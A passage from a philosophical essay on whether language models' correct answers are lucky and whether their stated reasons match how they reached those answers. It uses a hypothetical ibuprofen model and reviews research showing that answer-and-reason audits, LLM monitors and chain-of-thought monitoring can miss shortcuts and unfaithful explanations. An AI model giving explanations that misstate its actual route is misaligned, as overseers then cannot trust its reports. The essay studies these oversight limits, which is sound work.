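where logit(x) is log(x / (1 − x)), and a and b are constants fitted to each question. A higher z makes "yes" steadily more likely, and there is one point at which the model switches from mostly "no" to mostly "yes". If a model merely reacted to the wording of each question, no single number could predict its responses. But for highly capable models, a z inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions well, and the reverse also worked. Across this and two other subjects, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

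Earlier results are more mixed. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were confident when they had true evidence but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident, although it should have made no difference. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues found that a small Llama 3 model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. Under a strict definition that requires consistency, the model does not believe that platypuses are mammals, though many people would fail the same test.

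A sceptic can accept all of Smolin and Wilder's results and still deny that models believe anything. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that current systems mimic human thought without understanding the language they produce, and that a system can't believe what it doesn't understand. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents (systems built around a language model) can have beliefs on a wide range of philosophical accounts, though it allows that someone who ties belief to the inner workings of human minds may disagree. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that models have unified beliefs but accepts the word "belief" for carefully specified functional roles, and Smolin and Wilder's z seems to be one.

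Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 11% said that language models know things now and 54% said they do not. Of the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. When asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. Someone who answered "no" might think that models have no beliefs, that their beliefs lack justification, or that they are right too much by luck, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

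If models have no beliefs, it is still true that they don't know *p*, but not because their answers are right by luck. A thermometer has no beliefs and so doesn't know the temperature, but one stuck at 20 degrees gives a correct reading by luck when the temperature is 20 degrees. We can therefore ask whether a model's answer is right by luck without deciding whether the model believes it.

The functional test also can't distinguish between the versions of the ibuprofen model. Suppose the word "ulcer" controls the KEYWORD version's answer, the probabilities it gives, and the bets it accepts. Its responses would then be as consistent as the REASONING version's, and one hidden number would predict them equally well. So a model can have a belief in this sense whatever the belief is based on.

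### Does it have the justification it gives?

Smith's belief rested on his good evidence, so he had doxastic justification, whereas an unused reason provides only propositional justification. The FIXED-ANSWER version refuses every medicine and then looks for a reason, so it is more like the prejudiced juror who can recite the evidence than like Smith. It fails to know *p* because its answer doesn't rest on its good reason, which explains the failure without appealing to luck.

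The difference is easy to overlook when testing models. Fierro and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 had a justified true belief that platypuses are mammals by asking it to explain its answer step by step. They checked that the steps were correct and concluded that it did. All four ibuprofen versions would pass this test, because it checks whether the stated reason is sound, not whether the model used it.

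Fierro and colleagues also consider a better definition, adapted from Zagzebski's view, under which a model knows something only if what caused its belief was aimed at the truth. To apply this to an answer based on information in the prompt, they suggest looking inside the model to confirm that it used that information. This was also the most popular of their five definitions among the philosophers, with 62% agreeing, compared with 47% for justified true belief.

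One could reply that a model's justification need not be the reason it states. For a reliabilist, Haiku's belief that 36 plus 59 is 95 may be justified by the way it actually adds, whatever it says about carrying the 1. This reply supports the premise that the answer is justified but weakens the premise that it is right by accident, since a process reliable enough to justify an answer usually doesn't get it right by accident.

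A more basic objection is that models don't have reasons at all. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) raises it about explainable AI, methods for explaining the outputs of systems whose workings are hard to read. He argues against Zerilli (2022), who is concerned with explanations that justify automated decisions, and against Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, who use a case where a human overseer disagrees with an AI system to explore how explanations that give reasons could fit such systems.

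Graff considers two kinds of views about what it is to explain a decision by someone's reasons. On causal and dispositional views, people act for a reason partly because they take it to count in favour of what they do, and it is unclear how an opaque system's internal states could amount to such an attitude. On interpretative views, the explanation must show what is good about the decision from the decider's perspective. That requires a decider with recognisable beliefs and concerns, and someone who can accurately answer questions about why these matter. Graff argues that opaque systems and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions, and that we should speak of causal explanations instead.

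The other side's best reply is that Graff demands too much by requiring an attitude, since young children seem to believe things for reasons without that attitude. A weaker reply is that a language model, unlike a program that only sorts images or loan applications, can answer questions about why something matters. Those answers also have to be accurate, and Haiku's answer about carrying the 1 shows that they may not be.

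This dispute matters little here. The REASONING version differs from the KEYWORD version because an estimate of the bleeding risk comes between the ulcer and the "no". That is a causal claim of the kind Graff recommends. If he is right, we should stop calling the ulcer the model's own reason, but the two versions still work differently.

### Which answers are lucky?

Asking whether *p* could easily have been false doesn't help us judge the ibuprofen answers. The patient's ulcer is in the past, so ibuprofen is unsuitable in every nearby world where someone asks about this patient, and even the fixed "no" counts as safe. The coin toss that gave "prime" for 97 raised the same problem. We can solve it the same way here, by asking whether the method could easily have given a wrong answer to another question of the same kind.

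Suppose 300 of a clinic's 1,000 patients should avoid ibuprofen. The FIXED-ANSWER version is right about those 300 and wrong about the other 700. When it is right, it is only because the question happened to be about one of the 300, just as a stopped clock is right only if you happen to look at the right moment. On a ward where every patient has had an ulcer, it would always be right, but for the same kind of reason as Lackey's Janice, whose nostalgia always led her to the one real barn. Anyone who thinks Janice was lucky should think the same of the model.

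Whether the KEYWORD version is right by luck depends on how the records are written. In one hospital, doctors write down only the conditions a patient has had, so the word "ulcer" appears only in the records of patients who have had one. In another, a standard form prints "no history of ulcer" in the record of everyone who hasn't. The model gives the same correct "no" about the same patient in both hospitals. In the second, it is right by luck, like Henry among the fake barns, because it could just as easily have been given one of the negated records. In the first, its "no" is hardly lucky, but its "yes" to a patient on a blood thinner would still be wrong, so we have to say which of its answers we are judging.

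The MEMORISED version is reliable when the record matches the exam question it memorised, because it repeats the exam's answer, and only its explanation is misleading. If slightly altered records are common and still trigger the recall, the model has the same problem as the KEYWORD version in the second hospital. Altered riddles have misled leading models, which shows that this can happen.

Haiku's answer of 95 wasn't lucky either. Because 36 plus 59 is necessarily 95, we have to check for luck by considering other sums. Haiku's method works for those too, as long as its estimate is close enough.

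A model can also be lucky even though it used its stated reason. Suppose a clerk mixes up two files and the REASONING version receives another patient's record. That record mentions a bleeding ulcer, and the model correctly reasons from it that its patient should avoid ibuprofen. By coincidence, its actual patient has had a bleeding ulcer too. The stated reason is true, supports the answer, and produced it. But the model is right only by luck, since it would have given the same answer if its actual patient had always been healthy.

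| Case | Did the stated reason produce the answer? | Is the answer right by luck? |
|---|---|---|
| REASONING, correct file | Yes | No |
| REASONING, mixed-up files | Yes | Yes |
| FIXED-ANSWER | No | Yes |
| KEYWORD | No, only the word "ulcer" did | Yes where negated records are common, otherwise hardly |
| MEMORISED | No | No, as long as the record matches the exam item |
| Haiku's sum | Partly | No |

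An unused reason and a lucky answer are therefore different defects, and either can occur without the other. A model gives an unused reason when its explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer, and its answer is lucky if that route could easily have led to an error. The only row that closely fits Gettier's pattern is the one with the mixed-up files, where the model accurately describes how it got its answer.

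### Is generative AI always lucky when it is right?

Pritchard, whose account of luck uses the idea of safety, thinks that generative AI is reliable but unsafe. His example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but that you wouldn't trust, because a design flaw brings it close to failing every time. Pritchard also says that the belief that a lottery ticket will lose is unsafe, however long the odds, because it would be false if just a few balls fell slightly differently. If a small change would be enough to produce an error, the possibility of that error can therefore rule out knowledge even when it is very improbable.

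Pritchard bases his case against generative AI on its typical errors. It invents facts, and even sources to support them. It can describe one image correctly and fail completely on another that people can't tell apart from the first. When someone points out a false claim, it usually withdraws it at once, which he takes as a sign that it was neither confused nor trying to deceive. He concludes that it is indifferent to the truth. It gives true answers by default because it imitates people who know what they are talking about, but it can easily give false ones.

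Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which supports him. If a wrong answer has a 1% chance, the model may be only one unlucky draw away from giving it, like the holder of the lottery ticket. But if every possible error counted as close, hardly any source would be safe. Pritchard says we can learn the lottery result from a respected newspaper, even though newspapers sometimes misprint things, because they take great care over such results. Similarly, his parachutist has a second chute so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster.

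By that standard, some of a model's answers may be safe and others not. A model might be one random draw away from inventing a reference to an obscure court case but nowhere near a wrong answer to 36 plus 59. Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source, which describes the method very broadly. This raises the generality problem again, because "asking a language model" may be unsafe while "asking this model to add two small numbers" is safe. His point about indifference doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns why a system makes errors, and a careless source can still be far from error on an easy question while a careful one is close to error on a hard one.

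His argument doesn't depend on whether the model used its stated reason, and it would apply equally to a model that gave no reasons.

In a guest essay for VentureBeat, the philosophers Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman argue more broadly that a language model only continues patterns in text and does no reasoning. In their view, its true answers are Gettier cases, and the justifications it gives when asked are "Gettier justifications", convincing imitations of real ones. They compare people who rely on such answers to Dharmottara's thirsty traveller. Good evidence for the model's answer probably exists somewhere in its training data, but according to Kallay and Gehrman, that evidence played no part in producing the answer, just as the water under the rock played no part in producing the mirage.

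The comparison fails here because the mirage didn't depend on the water, whereas a model's answers depend heavily on what its training text contained. Kallay and Gehrman themselves say that a model trained on good data will quite likely be right. If mirages appeared mostly where there was water, travellers would be sensible to follow them.

The claim that models do no reasoning is also too strong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that internal representations, states that stand for things, drive part of what these models do. The experiment in which researchers swapped Haiku's Texas features for California ones supports this view. There is a wider dispute over whether models have real cognitive abilities or only match patterns, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace to deep disagreements about language and cognition.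 But we don't need to settle that dispute to see that Haiku got to Austin partly by way of Texas. Kallay and Gehrman's description fits the explanation the FIXED-ANSWER version gives, but not every true answer.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) agrees that better models won't solve the problem, because even an ideal language model generates claims without observing anything. It proposes systems that keep observation, computation and generation strictly separate, so that the conditions for Gettier cases can't arise. Such a design might stop a system from treating its own guesses as evidence, but it probably wouldn't help with the mixed-up files, because the wrong patient's record would enter the system as an observation.

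### Successful actions with wrong explanations

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested the connection between luck and explanation experimentally. He had Claude Opus 4.5 tune computer systems in repeated rounds and used GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model saw measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was holding the system back, chose a change and saw the result. An action counted as successful if it improved performance, and a hypothesis as correct if the measurements changed as it predicted.

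One task was to speed up ten small programs by giving hints to the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. The measurements reveal little about what happens inside the processor. In this task, 72% of the model's actions succeeded, but only 41% of its hypotheses were correct. The other task was to choose training settings for a small image-recognition network, where the measurements show much more directly what is going wrong. In that task, 60% of the model's actions succeeded and 90% of its hypotheses were correct.

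For one program, the model recommended processing several data items at once to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran at most about 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate hardly changed from 22.2%. Chacón Sartori calls this success lucky and compares it to a Gettier case.

The model's explanations in such cases were wrong, whereas the reason stated in the ibuprofen reply is sound. It is also doubtful that the successes were lucky. Chacón Sartori suggests that the model's actions worked because its training had given it rules of thumb that do speed programs up. If so, its route was reliable but its explanation of that route was wrong, much as in Haiku's sum. A cook who salts boiling water because she thinks it makes the pasta cook faster has the wrong theory, but it isn't luck that her pasta tastes good every time.

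The results don't establish Chacón Sartori's further conclusion that the model's actions were not based on its explanations. The model may well have chosen its change to the program because of its false hypothesis about cache misses, just as Smith inferred a truth from his false belief about the Ford. Or it may have made a change it usually makes and added a hypothesis that played no part in the choice. The success rates would be the same either way. A failed remedy after a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the diagnosis played no part either, since doctors often prescribe a drug because of a correct diagnosis and find that the drug doesn't work.

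The rates are rough. If both cover the same rounds, between 31% and 59% of the compiler rounds combined a successful action with a failed hypothesis, and the totals aren't enough to narrow that range. The test of the hypotheses is also only a proxy, because a measurement can change by coincidence and a real effect can be too small to show up. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. In a side experiment that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, the average success rate was never above about 33%, far below 72%, so the main result may depend a lot on the set-up. He tested only two tasks, but his results support his claim, which is only that a model can succeed with a wrong explanation or fail with a right one.

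### The reader's own luck

Even if a model has no beliefs, its readers do, and they can end up in Smith's position. Suppose Rosa asks the FIXED-ANSWER version whether her father, who has had a bleeding ulcer, can take ibuprofen. She knows nothing about the drug. From the reply, she concludes that the model took her father's ulcer into account when it advised against ibuprofen. She thinks a model that does this is probably right, so she concludes that this answer is right.

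Rosa's conclusion is true, and she has some justification for it, since the reply reads as if the model had considered the case. But she reached it through the false premise that the model answered as it did because of the ulcer. If her father had been healthy, the model would still have refused, and she might well have believed whatever reason it gave. Rosa bases her belief on her justification, unlike the FIXED-ANSWER version, so hers is a proper Gettier case.

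The false premise matters less if Rosa doesn't depend on it. If she also reads the warning about stomach ulcers on the packet, she has her own grounds for believing that her father should avoid ibuprofen. She is then like Smith having coffee with Brown in Barcelona. A doctor who reads the model's reply is already in this position, because she can judge the reason for herself without assuming that the model used it.

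Even without such a check, a reader with a false belief about the route can sometimes know that the answer is right. The belief that Haiku carried the 1 is false, but it entails the weaker belief that Haiku used a method of addition that works. This weaker belief is true and supports the same conclusion. If the reader's evidence supports it too, perhaps because Haiku has been right about many other sums, the case resembles that of Klein's professor, who was wrong only about the day his secretary told him of the appointment. Rosa has no such truth to rely on, because the FIXED-ANSWER version didn't use a method that works. With the KEYWORD version, whether she had one would depend on which hospital wrote her father's record.

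The MEMORISED version resembles a case Pritchard borrows from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teacher teaches evolution well because that is her job. Her pupils probably assume, wrongly, that she accepts the evidence she presents. Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out, but he also says they can and should rely on what she tells them. What she teaches comes from people who worked it out from the evidence, and the memorised "no" presumably does too.

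Pritchard's warning about generative AI applies only to people whose sole ground for believing something is an AI system's output. He accepts that people can gain knowledge with AI's help if they also have independent support. Rosa gets that support from the packet, which confirms both the model's answer and its reason. But the packet doesn't show how the model reached its answer, so she may still believe that the model considered her father's ulcer.

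## Why checking answers and stated reasons does not reveal the route

An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether a model is fit for use, usually has more expertise than Rosa and many more replies to read. Neither advantage reveals how the model reached its answers if the overseer sees only questions, answers and stated reasons, and if models with different routes would give the same replies. A short probability argument supports this, but it relies on an assumption that holds for some sets of questions but not others.

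### Why the odds do not move

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a hospital's model is the REASONING version of the ibuprofen model, which estimates the risk of bleeding, or the KEYWORD version, which reacts to the word "ulcer". She puts a series of questions to it, her *audit set*, and gives a verdict on each reply. If q is the question, a the answer and r the stated reason, then

verdict = V(q, a, r)

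The rule V can be as strict as she likes. She might ask a specialist to grade every reply, or have a second language model check each sentence against the medical literature. If the model writes a chain of thought, she can count all of it as part of r. The only restriction is that V uses nothing except q, a and r.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the argument compares probabilities rather than single replies. It assumes that for every question in the audit set, and for every possible answer and reason,

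P(a, r | q, REASONING) = P(a, r | q, KEYWORD)

The two versions must match in how often they give each combination of answer and reason, not just each answer and each reason. Suppose both answer "no" half the time and cite an ulcer half the time. If one cites the ulcer only when answering "no" and the other only when answering "yes", a doctor could tell them apart.

By Bayes' rule, the overseer should then update her odds like this:

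odds after = odds before × P(replies | REASONING) / P(replies | KEYWORD)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the replies favour one version over the other. Every reply is equally probable from either version, so the ratio stays at 1 however many replies the overseer reads. If she thought REASONING three times as likely as KEYWORD before the audit, she should still think so afterwards. Her verdicts can't change this, because she worked them out from the replies.

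She may still learn something from the audit. Suppose she starts by giving REASONING a probability of 30%, KEYWORD 10%, and FIXED-ANSWER, the version that refuses every medicine, 60%. Then the model says "yes" for a healthy patient, which FIXED-ANSWER never would. Her probability for REASONING should rise to 75% and for KEYWORD to 25%. She has good grounds for being more confident in REASONING, but it is still only three times as likely as KEYWORD. An overseer who had never thought of KEYWORD would have finished the same audit certain that she had the REASONING version.

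The argument also applies to training. If developers reward sound reasons along with right answers, the reward still depends only on q, a and r, so two versions that give the same replies with the same probabilities earn the same reward on average. Training may still produce one of them more often, perhaps because a network learns to react to a word more easily than to estimate a risk, and the reward does not correct this.

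Asking the model how it reached its answer produces another output but does not reveal the route. A model that really had carried the 1 would have described its addition just as Haiku did.

Two models seldom match exactly, and small differences add up over many explanations. Suppose 60% of the REASONING version's explanations mention the patient's age, compared with 50% of the KEYWORD version's. If 120 out of 200 explanations mention it, the likelihood ratio is 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰, or about 56, which is strong evidence for REASONING. However, the overseer can calculate this ratio only if she knows the two rates, and to measure them she would need models whose routes she already knew. If the rates differed by one percentage point instead of ten, she would also need about a hundred times as many explanations for equally strong evidence.

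*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result about whether a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as its developers intend for the reasons they intend. According to the paper, a finite test that records only inputs and outputs can't distinguish between two hypotheses about a model if both predict the same behaviour throughout the test. It recommends recording the model's internal states too, but does not claim that current tools for reading those states are good enough for firm guarantees.

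### Two hundred records and fifty more

Whether the assumption holds depends on which questions the overseer asks. Suppose her audit set contains 200 patients' records. A hundred of the patients have had an ulcer. The other hundred have no reason to avoid ibuprofen, and their records don't mention ulcers at all. The right answer is therefore "no" for the first hundred and "yes" for the rest.

The REASONING and KEYWORD versions both get all 200 right, the latter because the word "ulcer" appears in these records exactly when the patient has had one. Suppose both also write the same explanations, citing the risk of another bleed when they say "no" and the absence of any warning sign when they say "yes". A specialist who reads all 200 replies will give both versions full marks, and her odds on which version is which should not change.

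The overseer now adds 50 records that contain the phrase "no history of ulcer", again for patients who can take ibuprofen. The REASONING version outputs "yes" for all 50, and the KEYWORD version outputs "no" for all 50.

| Records | REASONING | KEYWORD | FIXED-ANSWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a past ulcer | 100 right | 100 right | 100 right |
| 100 with no mention of an ulcer | 100 right | 100 right | 0 right |
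| 50 with "no history of ulcer" | 50 right | 0 right | 0 right |

If the versions always followed their rules, one of these 50 records would have been enough to tell them apart. Real models are less regular, but the evidence still builds up fast. If the REASONING version answered 95% of such records correctly and the KEYWORD version 5%, each right answer would multiply the odds in favour of REASONING by 19, and two would multiply them by 361.

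So the overseer can't distinguish the versions using a single reply, or any audit set on which their replies agree, but she can once she asks a question on which they differ. Behaviour can therefore provide some evidence about the route. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), which proposes a way to audit tests of reasoning, puts a similar limit on its own conclusions: what a test can identify depends on the set of questions its designers have declared.

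She also has to score the records with the phrase "no history of ulcer" separately, because an overall score can hide errors on them. Over all 250 records, the KEYWORD version scores 80%, which is low enough that most people would notice a problem. If she had added only ten records with the phrase, it would have scored 200 out of 210, or about 95%, and a hospital might well accept that. The overall score wouldn't show that all ten errors were of one kind.

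A perfect score on all 250 doesn't prove that the model estimates the bleeding risk. A slightly better keyword rule, which ignores the word "ulcer" when "no history of" comes before it, would also get everything right. It would fail on "has never had an ulcer" or "mother had an ulcer", so the overseer could add those phrases and then others. Each addition excludes some rules, and the remaining ones are more and more elaborate, until it is easier to believe that the model takes account of the patient's condition. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which routes are likely in the first place, since every remaining rule fits the replies equally well.

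How a model answers in general also does not necessarily show how it reached a particular answer. A model could estimate the bleeding risk only when a record contains a negation, and otherwise react to the keyword. It would get all 250 records right, but for the hundred patients who have had an ulcer, its "no" would still come from the word alone. The overseer's 50 extra records would show that the model *can* estimate the risk, and she would naturally but wrongly assume that it had done so for the other patients.

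### A machine with every reply in a table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that seems to show that no audit set, however large, would detect every route. Block was arguing against a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that view, anything that can respond sensibly to whatever the judge types is intelligent.

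An hour-long typed conversation can go only finitely many ways. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine always responds sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

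He also gives a more ordinary example. Jones, who knows little about chess, plays two grandmasters at once. He copies each one's moves against the other, so that in effect they are playing each other. Every move Jones makes is a grandmaster's, so someone who watched only one board would take him for a genius, while someone who watched both would see that he was copying.

Block accepts that nobody could build the Aunt Bertha machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the machine needs about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were just the ability to respond sensibly, any machine with that ability would have to count as intelligent, even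 one too large to build.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how severe the physical limit is. He estimates that speech contains about 16.7 bits of information per second, so there are about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations that last t seconds. A store of N bits can therefore cover conversations of at most

t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

Even if the machine filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any atom, t would be only about 37 seconds. A universe with ten times the radius would add just 0.6 seconds, because the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber reduces the limit to about 27 seconds because signals take time to cross a machine of that size.

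To get around the limit, Block suggests that the judge could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, or that the programmers could combine a smaller table with a "bag of tricks" for changing the subject. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) rejects the bag of tricks as vaguely imagined and insists that the table must be exhaustive. That seems fair, since a program with enough tricks to handle any conversation might no longer be so obviously stupid.

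Block is probably right about the definition, and Shieber about what anyone could build. Shieber's point matters more to an overseer, and it should reassure her that no model has memorised an answer to every possible question. But it doesn't rule out memorised answers to her audit set, which is much smaller. A table of replies to 200 questions would fit in a small file, and a model may have memorised something like it if those questions were in its training data.

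She can guard against this by choosing her questions at random from a very large range. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how unlikely a model is to pass such a test by luck. If it could answer fewer than half of all the questions in the range, the probability that it would get at least three quarters of k random questions right is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For the 200 records, it is about 1 in 268,000 if the overseer drew them at random. Shieber concludes that a machine that passes such a test almost certainly has a general ability to respond sensibly, and that this ability can't come from a table, because the table would be too big.

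That is a good answer to memorisation, but it doesn't exclude the KEYWORD version. Shieber deliberately allows for some errors in a "general ability", since people make errors too. If 1% of a hospital's records contain the phrase "no history of ulcer" and the rest are like the original 200, the KEYWORD version gives the right answer for about 99% of them and has the general ability by his standard. A random sample of 200 records would include none with that phrase about 13% of the time, or about 82% of the time if only 0.1% of the records contained it. If the hospital's doctors never write down conditions that a patient has *not* had, even testing on the complete archive would not distinguish the two versions. The keyword rule is also tiny, so a limit on storage would not exclude it.

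Two routes can give the same answer to every possible question even when neither uses a lookup table. Consider two short programs that add whole numbers and are always right. One carries, and the other uses the idealised version of Haiku's method, which combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. If both output the explanation that they carried the 1, no set of sums, however large, will show which one did.

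Even so, the programs differ internally, because only one of them forms an estimate. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports the same pattern in systems built to behave alike. It concludes that "behavior alone cannot decide between implementations", but that another recording or an intervention can.

Block objects to the particular way the Aunt Bertha machine works, and would not think less of either program merely for working differently. He says we could meet Martians who behaved just as we do but whose minds processed information quite differently, and that it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

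### Errors in the text, and texts without errors

In the cases so far, the stated reasons were sound, so the overseer had no mistakes to find in them. Her task looks easier when a right answer comes with bad reasoning, because she can catch the mistake by reading. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines how well language models catch such mistakes, and whether telling them the right answer helps.

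Researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve, in numbered steps, 79 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI systems. Physicists and language models then looked for the first false statement in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the steps. The researchers did not insert any of the errors.

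Eight other language-model monitors were then tested, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. Each had to determine whether a solution contained an error and, if so, locate the first one. It judged every solution once without the right answer and once with it. When the answer was provided, the instructions labeled it "known correct" and included a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

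When a solution's answer was wrong, access to the correct answer raised the monitors' error detection rate by 29.9 percentage points. But on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error, detection fell by 8.3 points, from roughly 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the fall may be due to chance. Yeadon and colleagues claim only that there was no evidence of improvement.

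The overall scores hid this difference. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates, the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. With the right answer, the monitors' mean rose from 0.637 to 0.796, which looks like much better checking of reasoning. Now consider a rule that reads no reasoning and simply flags every solution with a wrong answer. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and passes all 130 sound ones, so it scores

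(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888

This beats the monitors' average, although the rule finds none of the 24 errors that lie behind a right answer.

A further experiment confirmed that the monitors relied heavily on comparing answers. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of them solutions with wrong answers but told them the answers were correct. The monitors' flagging rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than when monitors were given the correct answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had previously identified the exact step that was wrong, it passed the solution after being told the answer was correct.

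The reverse also happened when the researchers presented a wrong answer as correct alongside a sound solution. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In about 83% of the new flags, the monitors placed the error in a middle step of the reasoning, although the labels showed no error there. The monitors' stated reasons were thus unreliable in much the same way as the reasons they were supposed to check.

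In this collection, 107 of the 237 solutions (about 45%) contained an error, but only 24 of the 154 with right answers did (about 16%). A monitor can therefore reasonably treat a right answer as evidence against an error, but doing so makes it more likely to pass the solutions in which the answer is right despite an error.

Most of the 24 errors had little to do with how the model got its answer. Eight were in passages the model later corrected or abandoned, seven were side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to affect the result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one of these, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but argued from the amplitude of the vibration instead of the frequency. The mute's extra mass happens to lower both. If the model relied on that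 argument, it was right by luck, though a reader had a chance to notice, unlike in the ibuprofen case.

The result for the 24 solutions is imprecise because there are so few of them, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16. The experiment with false assurances is more reliable because it used the same solutions throughout and depended mainly on whether their answers were right, which is much easier to establish.

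Better monitors would find more of these errors, but they wouldn't solve the overseer's problem with the ibuprofen model. A perfect monitor would correctly pass all four versions' replies, as well as the 130 solutions without errors. If one of the models recalled an answer from its training data and then wrote out a valid derivation, its solution is among those 130, and the physicists had no way to know.

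### Do hard questions force the written reasoning to do the work?

The ibuprofen question is easy enough that a capable model could answer it without writing anything down first. But Barez and colleagues argue that a model is more likely to need its written steps when the problem is hard. An overseer might therefore trust the written reasoning on hard questions even if she can't trust it on easy ones.

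This reply is partly right, since the small networks that Pengmei and colleagues trained needed written steps in order to follow a chain of facts. But the reply also includes the further claim that the steps state everything the answer depends on, which can be false even when the answer does depend on the steps.

Suppose a mechanic asks a model to find the fault in a car from several pages of sensor readings. The model can't do this in one go, so it needs written steps to narrow the fault down to the battery or the alternator. The remaining evidence slightly favours the alternator, and the model cites that evidence and gives the alternator as its answer, which is right. But the make of the car, not that evidence, decided the final choice, because the model's training data contained many complaints about that maker's alternators. The written reasoning doesn't mention the influence of the make.

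Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer and still leave out something that helped to produce it. They gave models hard classification problems and concentrated on cases where the models almost never reached the right answer without a chain of thought. They compared the models' answers with and without a particular fact in the question to estimate how often that fact must have influenced the right answers, then checked how often the models treated it as relevant in their chains of thought. Some facts clearly influenced the right answers, but the models hardly ever acknowledged this.

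Bürger and colleagues respond by distinguishing three degrees of necessity. In the first, a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer, but not to take account of a particular fact. In the second, it needs the written reasoning for that fact too, but the fact only influences steps that are mainly about something else. In the third, it needs a sustained stretch of processing devoted mainly to the fact. They suspect that a chain of thought becomes a reliable guide only in the third case, and only if the stretch is long enough. This could explain why Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors could follow models' reasoning well, since their tasks probably required such a stretch. The suspicion is still a hypothesis, because the new experiments did not reach the third degree of necessity.

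If the hypothesis is right, shortcuts will be hard to detect in a model's written reasoning, because reacting to a single word takes very little processing. A model that has to write several paragraphs to work out a safe dose may still react to the word "ulcer" without writing anything about that reaction. Complicated influences are the most likely to need written steps, but they are also more likely to resemble real reasoning.

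These results come from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models probably have. Deciding which influences are important enough for an explanation to mention is also partly a matter of judgement, since a model needn't list everything that made its answer slightly more likely. The method estimates how often a fact influenced the answers across many attempts, so it can't show whether the fact influenced any particular answer.

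Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, an overseer can't discover this from the answer and reasons alone, because a model that had the answer from the start could produce the same solution. Bürger and colleagues had to make the models answer without a chain of thought and see how often they failed.

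## Tests of what produced an answer, and what each can miss

An *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a process, can distinguish between routes that otherwise produce the same answers, as *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) points out. An overseer can change the question given to a model, its written reasoning or its internal states. Developers can also reward a model during training when its answers depend on its reasoning. Each approach exposes some deviant routes and misses others.

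### Changing the question

The simplest intervention is to change the fact the model cites. Deleting the ulcer from the patient's record does not distinguish the REASONING and KEYWORD versions of the ibuprofen model, so an overseer also needs to try other changes. The table assumes a patient with no other reason to avoid ibuprofen. Its last column is for a model that works like the receptionist whose card reads "Past ulcer: no ibuprofen", who understands the record but does not think about bleeding.

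| Change to the record | REASONING | KEYWORD | Receptionist's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the ulcer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negate it: "no history of ulcer" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paraphrase it: "once bled from a sore in the stomach lining" | No | Yes | No |
| Replace it with a broken wrist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace it with a blood thinner | No | Yes | Yes |

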